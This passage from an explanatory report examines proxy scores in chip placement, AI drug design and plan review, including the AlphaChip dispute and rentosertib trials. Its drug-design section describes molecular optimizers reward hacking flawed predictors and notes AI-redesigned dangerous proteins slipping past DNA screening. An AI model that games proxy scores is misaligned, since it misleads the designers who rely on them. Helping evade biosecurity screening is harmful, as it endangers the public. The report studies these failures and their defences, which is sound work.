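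The usual proxy is *half-perimeter wirelength*. For each net, the program finds the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its connection points, and adds the rectangle's width and height. The score is the sum over all nets:

HPWL = Σ [(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)]

For example, a net that joins points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6) needs a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so it adds 8 to the score. A computer can calculate the score for a whole chip in seconds. *RollPlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still uses this measure to guide its search, because the exact wire length is unknown until after global routing.

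Shorter wires tend to save time and power, but the total wire length doesn't show whether any single wire is too long. For example, if a signal takes one unit of time to travel one unit of length, and every signal must arrive within 8 units of time, then no signal's path can be longer than 8 units.

| Layout | Net 1 | Net 2 | Net 3 | Total length | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 | one signal 2 units late |
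| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | every signal 1 unit early |

A program that minimizes wirelength returns X, which misses the deadline.

Google's method, now called AlphaChip, uses a broader proxy. It places macros one at a time and learns from a reward that it receives only when the layout is complete. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) describes this reward as the negative of a *proxy cost* with three parts: wirelength, density (how crowded the components are) and congestion (how crowded the wires will be). None of these measures timing or power directly. In the paper's tests, wirelength had a weight of 1 and the other two had weights of 0.5. With these weights, Google's published result for Ariane, a small open-source processor with 133 macros, has a proxy cost of 0.098 + 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.868, or about 0.79, and more than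 half of this comes from congestion.

### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose a program scores 1,000 layouts and keeps the one with the highest score. Let P be a layout's proxy score and Q its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. If P and Q are jointly normal with correlation r, then Q = rP + √(1 − r²)E, where E is noise with a mean of zero, independent of P. Choosing the highest P doesn't raise E on average, so the expected quality of the chosen layout is r times its expected score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24, so the chosen layout is on average 3.24r standard deviations better than a random one. That is 2.3 standard deviations if r = 0.71, and 0.16 if r = 0.05.

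A designer who trusted the winning score would expect a quality of 3.24 and, on average, be disappointed by 3.24(1 − r). Decision analysts call this disappointment the *optimizer's curse*. Multiplying every score by r corrects the forecast but leaves the same layout in first place. Searching more layouts also helps little when r is low. The best of a million layouts scores about 4.9, so with r = 0.05 its expected quality rises only from 0.16 to 0.24, while the disappointment grows from 3.1 to 4.6. The same arithmetic applies to ranking molecules by a predicted property.

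Chen and Han measured how well the scores available at each stage predict final timing. They made 20 layouts of each of ten circuits, ran all 200 through detailed routing, and compared the rankings. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to their average correlations.

| Score | Correlation with final worst slack | Hours per layout | Expected quality of the best of 1,000 |
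|---|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | under 0.01 | −0.1 |
| Timing estimate before the clock tree | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Final timing | 1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The correlation varied widely between circuits after the clock tree, from −0.31 to 0.83. After global routing, it was at least 0.78 for every circuit.

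A good proxy can be a better choice than the real result when time is short. In 200 hours, one machine could estimate timing after global routing for 1,000 layouts or measure the final timing of only 54. The layout with the best estimate would have an expected quality of 2.8, compared with about 2.3 for the best of the 54.

The near-zero correlation for wirelength is noisy because it is based on just twenty layouts per circuit. All of those layouts came from one placement program run with different settings, which probably produced few terrible ones, so wirelength might still separate a terrible layout from a decent one.

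### Shorter wires, later signals

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) ran six AI-based placement methods through the full design process on 20 circuits. It compared the results with those of the standard program in OpenROAD, a free set of chip design tools. The table shows three of the six methods. A value of 1 matches the standard program, and lower is better throughout.

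| Method | Macro wirelength | Final wirelength | Worst slack | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

WireMask-EA made the half-perimeter wirelength of the macros 35% shorter than the standard program did, but its finished circuits had 10% more wire than the standard program's. Of the six methods, AutoDMP had the shortest final wires but the worst timing, while MaskPlace had the longest wires on both measures and the best timing.

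In these figures, wirelength that counts only macros predicts the final wirelength poorly, although a count that includes the standard cells predicts it very well. Final wirelength also predicts timing poorly. On Ariane, AutoDMP's layout had 17% less wire than the standard program's, but its latest signal was almost twice as late. Wang and colleagues explain that the later repair step added fewer *buffers*, small amplifiers that speed up a signal, and the most critical paths stayed slow.

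Chen and Han quote this benchmark's correlation of −0.08 between macro wirelength and worst slack. All six AI methods did worse than the standard program on worst slack, but two had a slightly better total slack and one saved 2% of the area. The results are therefore more mixed than Chen and Han's claim that all six made the chips worse.

Google's broader proxy cost was little better at predicting timing. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with a proxy cost below 1 and calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with final wirelength and 0.32 with power, but only 0.05 with worst slack and 0.09 with total slack. Thirty layouts are too few to rule out a true correlation of about 0.3 with timing. Leaving out layouts with higher proxy costs also tends to lower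 the correlation, but the low-cost range matters most because the final stages of a search involve choosing among good layouts.

Some evidence supports using wirelength as a score. Across 40 layouts of eight chips, Xue and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between final wirelength and total slack, meaning that layouts with more wire tended to have more total lateness. The correlation with worst slack was only −0.10. The chips also differ in size, and a larger chip is likely to have both more wire and more late signals, so part of the −0.65 may reflect size.

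Uchendu, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *See it to Place it*. They had a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, suggest where macros should go. They scored 2,000 layouts per design by wirelength because the full process was too slow to run during the search. They then took their layouts of four designs through detailed routing. These layouts had the best total slack, or tied for it, on every design, but on two designs most or all of the methods tied, and on a third they differed by less than 0.2%. The only clear gain was on Ariane, where total lateness was 15% lower than with the same placement program without the suggestions.

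### Optimizing a predicted result

If timing after global routing is a good proxy, a program can try to predict it. Chen and Han trained a neural network on 5,000 layouts of ten circuits, each labelled with its timing after global routing. Collecting the labels took about 63 hours. Their placement program then moved components in the direction the network predicted would improve timing. On five other circuits, the program improved final worst slack by an average of 22% and total slack by 51% over OpenROAD's standard program, with almost no change in power.

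The prediction is still a proxy. In a test on one processor, following the network's predictions improved the true timing for about 20 steps. After step 22 the timing got worse because the layout had moved too far from anything in the training data. As with the clinic's hours, going too far did harm, though here the loss was small. The network also ranked layouts less accurately when another placement program had made them, with an average correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.77. Its accuracy on unfamiliar circuits is uncertain because Kendall's correlation averaged 0.58 on the five test circuits, but only 0.07 to 0.28 when the network trained on nine of the original circuits and ranked layouts of the tenth.

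Another approach is to learn the score from experts. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what expert designers know, such as how to avoid awkward gaps between macros, is hard to write as a formula. They collected expert-assisted layouts of two chips, including Ariane, and trained models on each chip to score the expert's chosen position above the alternatives. On Ariane, one model picked out the expert's position almost every time, but the layouts it led to had worse routing and timing than those from a less accurate model. Accuracy at recognizing an expert's choices was therefore also an unreliable proxy for layout quality.

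### The dispute over AlphaChip

In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their method could produce chip layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and *simulated annealing*, an older technique that makes random changes, keeps those that help and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Google released code in January 2022. According to Cheng and colleagues, neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025, and they had to reverse-engineer two important components.

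A 2022 study inside Google concluded that well-implemented annealing outperformed the new method. Cheng and Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, published a similar finding in 2023. Google's researchers objected that the San Diego group had skipped *pre-training*, which trains AlphaChip on other circuits first. They also said the group had used far too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested on older manufacturing processes than Google's.

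The group's updated assessment, which a journal accepted in December 2025, responds to each of these objections. It starts from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, doubles the recommended length of training and adds circuits for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. It also uses 256 computing processes to gather training data, up from 26. Google had used 512, but its earlier paper indicated that using more processes mainly saves time.

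The updated tests cover three circuits, each in three manufacturing processes, for a total of nine cases. The table shows the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in a 45-nanometre process. Lower values are better in every column.

| Who or what placed the macros | Proxy cost | Lateness of the latest signal (picoseconds) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 230 | 3,013 |
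| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Commercial program | 1.02 | 144 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 1.06 | 205 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.15 | 191 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 97 | 322 |

The human expert's layout has the worst proxy cost but the best timing, while the layout from annealing has the best proxy cost but the most total lateness. The contrast is unusually sharp in this case, but the layout with the lowest proxy cost did not have the lowest total lateness in any of the nine cases.

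These results count against the claim that AlphaChip matches or beats people. On the two larger circuits, human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip in five of six cases. The comparison with annealing is closer than the paper's conclusion suggests. Annealing had the lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and the shorter final wires in seven, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in more than half. AlphaChip also needed far more computing, with about 21,500 processor-hours on BlackParrot against about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial program.

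Google was partly right about pre-training. Pre-training saved little time on Ariane, although Google had reported that starting from scratch took five times as long. But on a circuit with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn at all without pre-training and produced a good layout with it.

Cheng and colleagues built that circuit by joining four copies of Ariane. It was a response to Google's best remaining argument, that the company has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. In 10 hours, annealing produced a layout with 12% less wire and a slightly lower proxy cost than the one AlphaChip produced in 189 hours. But four copies of a small processor may not resemble a block from one of Google's chips, and the available files lacked the information needed to calculate final timing.

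Production use is good evidence that AlphaChip can make layouts good enough to manufacture. It doesn't show whether another method would have done better on the same blocks, and outsiders can't test this without Google's designs. Both sides have something at stake, since Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce. The evidence from circuits that anyone can test favours the critics, particularly on cost.

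### From a bad layout to a finished chip

A poor layout seldom injures anyone, because every layout has to pass several tests before anybody depends on the chip. Some layouts fail at routing, when the program can't fit all the wires. When Chen and Han generated training layouts with random settings, only about 65% got through placement and the later steps. In tests by Uchendu and colleagues, three rival methods each produced at least one layout that the router couldn't finish.

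Timing analysis then calculates when signals will arrive and lists the late ones. The target clock cycle in the BlackParrot test was 1.3 nanoseconds, or about 770 million cycles a second, and all six layouts missed it. In the annealing and pre-trained AlphaChip layouts, signals arrived up to 0.23 nanoseconds late, so the chip would have to slow to about 650 million cycles a second. With the human expert's layout, it could run at about 715 million. Chip designers would see these figures before manufacturing anything, and could repair the layout, try another or accept a slower chip.

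Design-rule checks test whether wires and other shapes are wide enough and far enough apart to manufacture. They are a weak measure of a layout's quality. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, nearly every layout passed, whatever its timing. Finally, a company can make a small batch of test chips and run them at different temperatures and voltages before it sells any.

A layout can pass all these checks and still be worse than it needed to be. For one large circuit in a 12-nanometre process, the commercial program's layout used 8% less power than pre-trained AlphaChip's. If a company sold AlphaChip's version, its customers would pay for the extra electricity for as long as they used the chip, and would probably never know that a better layout had been possible.

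The checks also depend on information from the designers. Timing analysis uses a list of deadlines, and if a designer wrongly marks a path as exempt, the program won't report a late signal on it. If the circuit's logic is wrong, even a perfect layout will reproduce the mistake. Test chips can reveal both kinds of error, but engineers can't try every combination of inputs, temperature and voltage.

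Using a better proxy can make a check less independent. A search that optimizes the timing program's own estimates will tend to find layouts for which those estimates are too optimistic. Running the same program again will not reveal the error, so engineers may not discover it until they measure a test chip.

The later a fault appears, the more people it affects. If it appears before manufacture, the design team loses computing time and perhaps a few weeks. If it appears in a test chip, the company has to correct the design and may have to pay for new masks, the templates that print the circuit onto silicon. If it appears after the chip goes on sale, customers may have unreliable machines until the company replaces them. A late signal could injure someone if the chip controlled a car's brakes or a pacemaker, but the fault would have to get past every earlier check and the device's own safeguards.

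## Drug design: the tests between a proposed molecule and a patient

A drug design program depends on proxies even more than a chip placement program does. A chip designer can calculate a layout's final timing in a few hours, but finding out whether a molecule helps patients takes years and means giving it to some of them. However, a proposed molecule also faces more checks than a bus plan or a chip layout. Chemists have to make it, and it then goes through laboratory tests, animal studies and three phases of human trials.

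Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), has passed most of these tests. IPF scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the Phase 3 trial in July.

### What the program searches and scores

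A molecule optimizer searches over chemical structures. Many programs write a structure as a string of symbols for atoms and bonds, and build new strings one symbol at a time. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* names four proxies that these programs commonly score.

| What designers want | Proxy | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Activity against the disease | QSAR score | A statistical model that learned from molecules with measured activity |
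| Binding to the target protein | Docking score | A simulation that fits the molecule into the protein and estimates the attraction |
| A structure suited to being a drug | QED | A comparison of properties such as size with those of known drugs |
| Ease of synthesis | SA score | A formula that penalizes complex and unusual structures |

Other models predict particular kinds of harm. *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a program that steers away from molecules likely to block certain liver enzymes that break down many medicines.

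The program then has to combine these predictions into one objective. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) rates each property from 0 to 1 and takes the geometric mean. With equal weights, a molecule that scores 0.9 for activity, 0.9 for stability and 0.1 for absorption gets (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 0.43. An ordinary average would give it 0.63 and make the poor absorption look less serious.

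None of these proxies measures whether blocking the target protein helps patients. A program can design a perfect molecule for the wrong target.

### High scores for bad molecules

*In Search of Beautiful Molecules* explains a well-known weakness of docking scores, which is that a program can raise them by attaching long, flexible chains that touch the protein in more places. Suppose a molecule of 25 atoms has a score of 9, where higher is better, and each atom in an added chain contributes 0.2. Adding ten atoms raises the score to 11 but lowers the score per atom from 0.36 to 0.31. The longer molecule is also harder to make and less able to cross cell membranes.

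Models that learn from data fail in a similar way. *PairIT* (2026) trained a program to improve on a known molecule, the seed, and rewarded the program for predicted activity. Without a penalty for straying from the seed, the program settled on structures that were almost entirely unlike it and scored high only because the predictor was wrong about them. The paper's measure of successful designs fell to 0% in a task on passing from the blood into the brain, and to 22% in one on HIV. Adding the penalty brought the designs back towards their seeds while keeping activity high.

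Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It goes beyond the disappointment of picking the best of 1,000 chip layouts, because the search can generate new molecules of the kind that the predictor gets wrong. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* therefore considers a flawed score less dangerous when designers use it only to rank finished molecules than when a program generates molecules to optimize it.

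The usual defence is to keep the search near molecules that chemists have already measured. Programs often compare two molecules by their *Tanimoto similarity*, the number of structural features they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

Yoshizawa and colleagues tested this defence on EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs block. They used separate predictors for activity, stability in the body and passage through membranes. A molecule scored zero unless it was similar enough to at least one molecule in each predictor's training data. Their method also adjusted the three similarity thresholds, which ended at 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. The best designs were predicted to be active at concentrations below 10 nanomolar and shared a core structure with known EGFR drugs.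 One design was an already approved drug. Without the thresholds, the predicted properties still improved, but the molecules were very different from any known EGFR drug.

This comparison shows that an unrestricted search drifts away from its data, but not how many of the strange molecules would have failed. One of them might have been a real discovery. Strict thresholds favour close relatives of existing drugs, and if the predictors were trained on very different molecules, no structure may satisfy all the thresholds at once. QADD, another program in the *Fairness Definitions* review, uses a different remedy. It corrects the predictor by repeatedly retraining its quality model on the poor molecules its search finds.

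### How many designs fail in the laboratory?

Some of the clearest failure rates come from designed proteins, because several teams have reported how many they tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding to all five targets in one experiment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of the 322 small proteins (11%) bound their targets. Specialized programs had filtered the candidates before the laboratory made any, so most of the designs that passed the filter still failed to bind.

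The number of successes varied widely between targets. IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35, and TrkA for only one. At the average success rate of 11%, a laboratory needs to test 26 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. If each target had about 64 designs, TrkA's success rate was under 2%, and the laboratory would need to test about 190 for the same chance.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two of Anthropic's models designed proteins without human input into any design decision. Two outside laboratories made the designs and measured 1,320 of them against 15 targets, and 354 (27%) bound. Claude's ranking score was useful, but even among the designs ranked first for each target, only 49% bound. For one target, none of the designs bound, although proteins already known to bind it did so in the same test.

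*Latent-X* (2025), from the company Latent Labs, reported success rates above 90% on every target tested with small ring-shaped molecules called macrocyclic peptides. Across these programs, the share of designs rejected by a single binding test can range from under 10% to almost 90%. These figures can't be used to rank the programs, because the targets and types of molecule differ.

A protein that fails to bind wastes some laboratory time but injures nobody. Binding is only the first test, and Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on the potency or toxicity of its designs.

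For conventional drugs, Insilico Medicine makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules in each programme before it nominates a candidate for further development. The molecules it doesn't nominate are not all mistakes by the software, because chemists also make close variants to compare them.

### From the laboratory to human trials

Each later stage can reveal a different kind of fault.

| Stage | Can catch | Can miss |
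|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Structures that chemists can't make or that fall apart | Any effect on the body |
| Laboratory assays | Weak binding, no activity, damage to cells | Effects that arise only in a whole body |
| Animal studies | Organ damage, poor absorption, dangerous doses | Effects that differ between animals and people |
| Phase 1 | Common side effects and how long the drug stays in the body | Whether it works, and rare or slow harm |
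| Phase 2 | Large benefits or the lack of them, and unsuitable doses | Small benefits and uncommon harm |
| Phase 3 | Lack of benefit compared with a placebo or existing treatment | Rare harm, and harm that appears after the trial |

Shanehsazzadeh's data show one limit of animal studies. The laboratories tested 233 proteins against both the human target they bound and the mouse version of it, and only 130 bound both. A mouse study of the other 103 could reveal some kinds of toxicity, but not what happens when the protein binds its intended target.

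Rentosertib acted against scarring in several organs in animals, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then found it safe enough for further testing. Healthy people have no scarring to treat, so that trial could not show whether the drug worked.

By July 2026, Insilico had nominated 31 candidates, and 13 of them (42%) had clearance for human trials. Some of the other 18 may still be waiting for clearance, so the 42% is not a survival rate.

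The trade group BIO studied drug programmes across the industry from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52% of drugs moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 29% from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 58% from Phase 3 to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91% of those applications. Multiplying the four rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 about an 8% chance of approval. Some of the drugs that weren't approved may have worked, since companies also stop trials for lack of money.

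Phase 2 removes the largest share of drug candidates because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. A better molecule alone won't improve the odds of success much if the target is wrong. Insilico's researchers acknowledged in their trial paper that drugs discovered with AI had failed in Phase 2 about as often as others, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

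### Rentosertib in patients

The Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

| | Placebo | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 |
| Average change in lung capacity | −20.3 mL | +98.4 mL |
| 95% confidence interval | −116.1 to +75.6 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
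| Patients with serious adverse events | 3 | 7 |

The difference in lung capacity is about 119 mL, but the groups were small. Combining the two intervals gives a rough 95% range of −10 to +250 mL for the difference, so chance could explain it. Insilico reports that the benefit increased with the dose, which is some further evidence that the drug works. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

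Insilico described the rates of adverse events as similar across the groups. That is reasonable for all events together, which affected 71% to 83% of patients in each group. Serious events, however, were more than twice as common at the highest dose as on the placebo. If the drug made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15% of the time, so it proves little by itself. But serious events were most common in the group with the best lung results, and a larger trial has to measure both.

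Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients kept taking their standard medicines, some of which can also cause these problems. It describes an American trial designed for 60 patients, which would test whether the results hold outside China.

The Phase 3 trial should enrol 320 patients and last 52 weeks. It should give a much better estimate of the benefit, but it can still miss uncommon side effects. The table shows the chance of seeing a side effect at least once among the 54 patients who took the drug in Phase 2a, and among the 160 who would take it in Phase 3 if half the patients receive it.

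| True frequency | 54 patients | 160 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 15% |

Doctors would also have to recognize the case as a side effect, which is hard when the disease itself often makes patients seriously ill. Doctors may therefore not notice a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 until the drug is approved and many more people take it.

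### Patient deaths and the choice of molecule

Schrödinger, which sells molecular design software and also develops drugs, tested a leukaemia drug called SGR-2921 that blocks CDC7, a protein involved in cell division. The trial's registry entry, *Study of SGR-2921 in Relapsed/Refractory Acute Myeloid Leukemia or Myelodysplastic Syndrome* (2023), describes a Phase 1 study of safety and the highest tolerable dose in patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Schrödinger ended development after two treatment-related deaths, according to Fierce Biotech's *Schrödinger abandons CDC7 inhibitor after therapy is linked to 2 patient deaths*.

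Schrödinger considered that its drug SGR-2921 had contributed to the deaths of two patients in a phase 1 trial, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Schrödinger announces discontinuation of SGR-2921 programme*. Earlier tests in models derived from patients' leukaemia had been encouraging. The case shows that a molecule can pass laboratory and animal tests and still kill people. Phase 1 testing kept the drug from reaching larger trials, but only after the two patients had died.

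This doesn't show that an optimizer made a bad choice. If blocking CDC7 is dangerous for these patients, any molecule that blocked it well would have been dangerous too, and the mistake was choosing the target. If SGR-2921 harmed them by acting on some other protein, a better toxicity score might have ruled it out. The dose could also have been too high for patients who were already very ill. To blame the software, an investigator would have to show that it scored the molecule wrongly and that another available molecule would have been safer.

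That evidence is hard to get. Companies seldom publish the scores of the molecules they rejected, and nobody tests those molecules in patients. Chemists also change and select designs after the software proposes them, so the final molecule is rarely the program's choice alone. The public record therefore can't show how often optimizers have harmed patients, or that they never have.

Some harm would not appear in any safety report. If a program gives a low score to a molecule that would have worked, nobody makes it, and patients never learn what they missed. If it gives a high score to a harmless molecule that doesn't work, patients may spend a year in a trial that can't help them. For someone with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), that could be a large part of their remaining life.

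### When the reader wants a harmful molecule

All these tests protect patients because the people who run them want a safe medicine. Someone who wants a poison would not reject a plan for being dangerous, and would not run a clinical trial. Misuse is therefore a separate channel of harm. Even if the program works correctly and the reader understands its output, the reader's review offers no protection, because the reader intends the harm.

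In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that software for finding medicines could also propose large numbers of toxic molecules. They published the result as a warning and made none of the molecules. The proposals were only predictions, which can be wrong about poisons just as they can about medicines. But errors that would end a drug programme are less reassuring here, because a malicious user needs only one correct prediction.

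Protection has to come from other people, such as software companies that refuse dangerous requests and suppliers that check their customers' orders. Refusals alone can't be enough, because Shanehsazzadeh points out that every protein design model Claude used is open-source, so any laboratory could do such work.

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening programs missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The team told the screening providers before publishing, and the updated programs caught most but not all of these designs. Unlike the user's own review, screening still works when the user wants to cause harm, but only if the supplier does it.

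## What a reviewer can and cannot see in a plan

A reviewer usually has to judge a bus timetable or crew roster from what the program displays, without the years of testing that a drug goes through before doctors can prescribe it. Software can check that the plan meets the stated constraints and can often prove that no other plan does better on the stated objective. It can't show whether the plan's assumptions are true or whether the problem statement leaves something out, because it works only from that statement.

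A plan can therefore be opaque for two reasons. Sometimes the program has the relevant information but doesn't display it. AlphaRoute's program must have calculated ride times to enforce its limit on them, but the charts that Louisville's school district received didn't show them. In other cases the program never had the information. Better displays and explanations can fix the first problem, but they help with the second only if they prompt someone to notice what is missing.

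### What a solver can prove

Checking constraints is the easy part of reviewing a plan. For the three-stop bus route, a program adds up each child's ride time and compares it with the 30-minute limit. A program can check a roster with thousands of duties the same way, one rule at a time, even if finding the roster took hours.

Proving that a plan is optimal requires a *lower bound*, a figure that no feasible plan can beat. Every order of the three stops includes one drive from the garage, two drives between stops and one drive to the school. The shortest drives of each kind add up to 4 + 8 + 9 + 7 = 28 minutes, so 28 minutes is a lower bound. The order A, B, C takes 33 minutes, so a reviewer who knew only these two figures could be sure that no other plan would save more than five minutes.

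A solver closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases. Any order starting at B takes at least 11 + 8 + 9 + 7 = 35 minutes, and any order starting at C takes at least 38, so neither can beat 33. The two orders starting at A take 33 and 36 minutes, which proves that A, B, C is optimal. On large problems, the solver may stop early and report the remaining gap.

Solvers can be wrong about whether a plan is feasible or optimal. Most of them round numbers to save time. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial solver was the most effective option for their method, but that rounding could make the solver's results incorrect. They cite tests in which exact arithmetic made a solver about eight times slower. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025)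 cites many reports of solvers returning infeasible plans or wrongly reporting that a plan was optimal.

One remedy is *proof logging*, in which the solver records its reasoning in a certificate, a file that a separate program can check. The free solver described in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) can write certificates, and the extra work takes no longer than solving the problem. For programs that plan sequences of actions, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, developed certificates that let a third party verify that a plan is optimal or that no plan exists. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) describes certified optimality as already part of the infrastructure of solver competitions.

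A certificate only covers the problem that the solver received, so it can't reveal a wrong travel time.

### An optimal schedule that nobody can use

Suppose a hospital has to schedule four operations in two theatres, starting at 8:00. Including cleaning, the hip and gallbladder operations take two hours each, and the wrist and hernia operations take one hour each. Each patient has a different surgeon, and all the surgeons are free until noon. The constraints are that each theatre holds one operation at a time and that everything ends by noon. The objective is to finish the last operation as early as possible.

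| Plan | Theatre 1 | Theatre 2 | Last operation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Hip 8:00–10:00, hernia 10:00–11:00 | Wrist 8:00–9:00, gallbladder 9:00–11:00 | 11:00 |
| Q | Hip 8:00–10:00, hernia 10:00–11:00 | Gallbladder 8:00–10:00, wrist 10:00–11:00 | 11:00 |

Both plans meet every constraint. Both are also optimal, because six hours of surgery in two theatres must take at least three hours, so the program may return either plan.

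But the hospital can't use plan P, because it schedules the hip and wrist operations both for 8:00, and both need the hospital's only mobile X-ray machine. Nobody mentioned the machine in the problem statement, so the plan passes every check, as in the example where a language model's code left out the ride limit.

The timetable doesn't list the machine either. A manager reading plan P would see a tidy morning schedule that finishes an hour early, while a nurse who books the equipment would probably notice the clash at once. But even the nurse might miss it in a timetable for 40 theatres.

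### Asking why the program chose a plan

A *contrastive explanation* answers a question of the form "why this and not that?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a general method in which the software adds the user's alternative as a constraint, plans again and compares the two plans.

For example, a parent at stop A might ask why the bus doesn't start at stop C. If the program has to start there, it returns C, B, A, which takes 38 minutes instead of 33, but the child at stop A rides for 7 minutes instead of 29. The parent learns that the objective ignores ride length, which the original timetable did not make clear. Similarly, a nurse who asked why the wrist operation wasn't last would get plan Q and learn that moving the operation doesn't change the finishing time. But the nurse would have to suspect a problem before asking.

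A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the data would have to change for the program to make a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) gives the examples of a patient who was refused an earlier surgery date and a region that did not get a relief depot. The bus program would choose C, B, A if the ride limit were below 29 minutes, or if the drive from the garage to C took less than 9 minutes instead of 14. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) uses the same idea to explain why a generator isn't running, by finding how electricity demand would have to change for it to run. Exact explanations became harder to compute as the network grew, but a faster approximate method gave nearly as good ones.

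*Sensitivity analysis* measures how far a number can change before the plan breaks a constraint or stops being the best. In the order A, B, C, a delay of more than one minute on any of the three drives after stop A would break the ride limit. The drive from the garage to C would have to be more than five minutes shorter before another order became better. A reviewer with time to check only one drive time should therefore check one between stop A and the school.

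This makes sensitivity analysis the most useful of these methods for finding risky assumptions. However, it usually changes one number at a time, and several small errors together can make a plan fail even if none of them would alone. It also can't test the effect of an X-ray machine that isn't in the data.

### Offering several plans

A program can also return several good plans and let the reviewer choose. A nurse who saw plans P and Q side by side would be more likely to think about what happens at 8:00. The plans have to differ in ways that matter, since the ten shortest routes may be nearly identical.

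However, people may not choose the more helpful plan. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants said which plan they expected to help more, then followed one of the two, assigned at random, using a calculator or web search. The researchers measured helpfulness by how accurately and quickly people answered. The preferred plan was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, when guessing would give 50%. Participants did about as well with plans they rejected as with plans they chose.

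Some faults appeared only when people tried the plan. One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand team. Participants preferred a plan with a single search, but the search returned an irrelevant page for one of them. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer.

Plans for bus routes and rosters come with figures such as cost and longest ride, which should make two plans easier to compare than two lists of instructions. The figures don't show faults that nobody has measured.

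*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a simpler kind of choice by showing people an AI model's top two answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first answer was right. When the first answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

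### Rules and code that people can read

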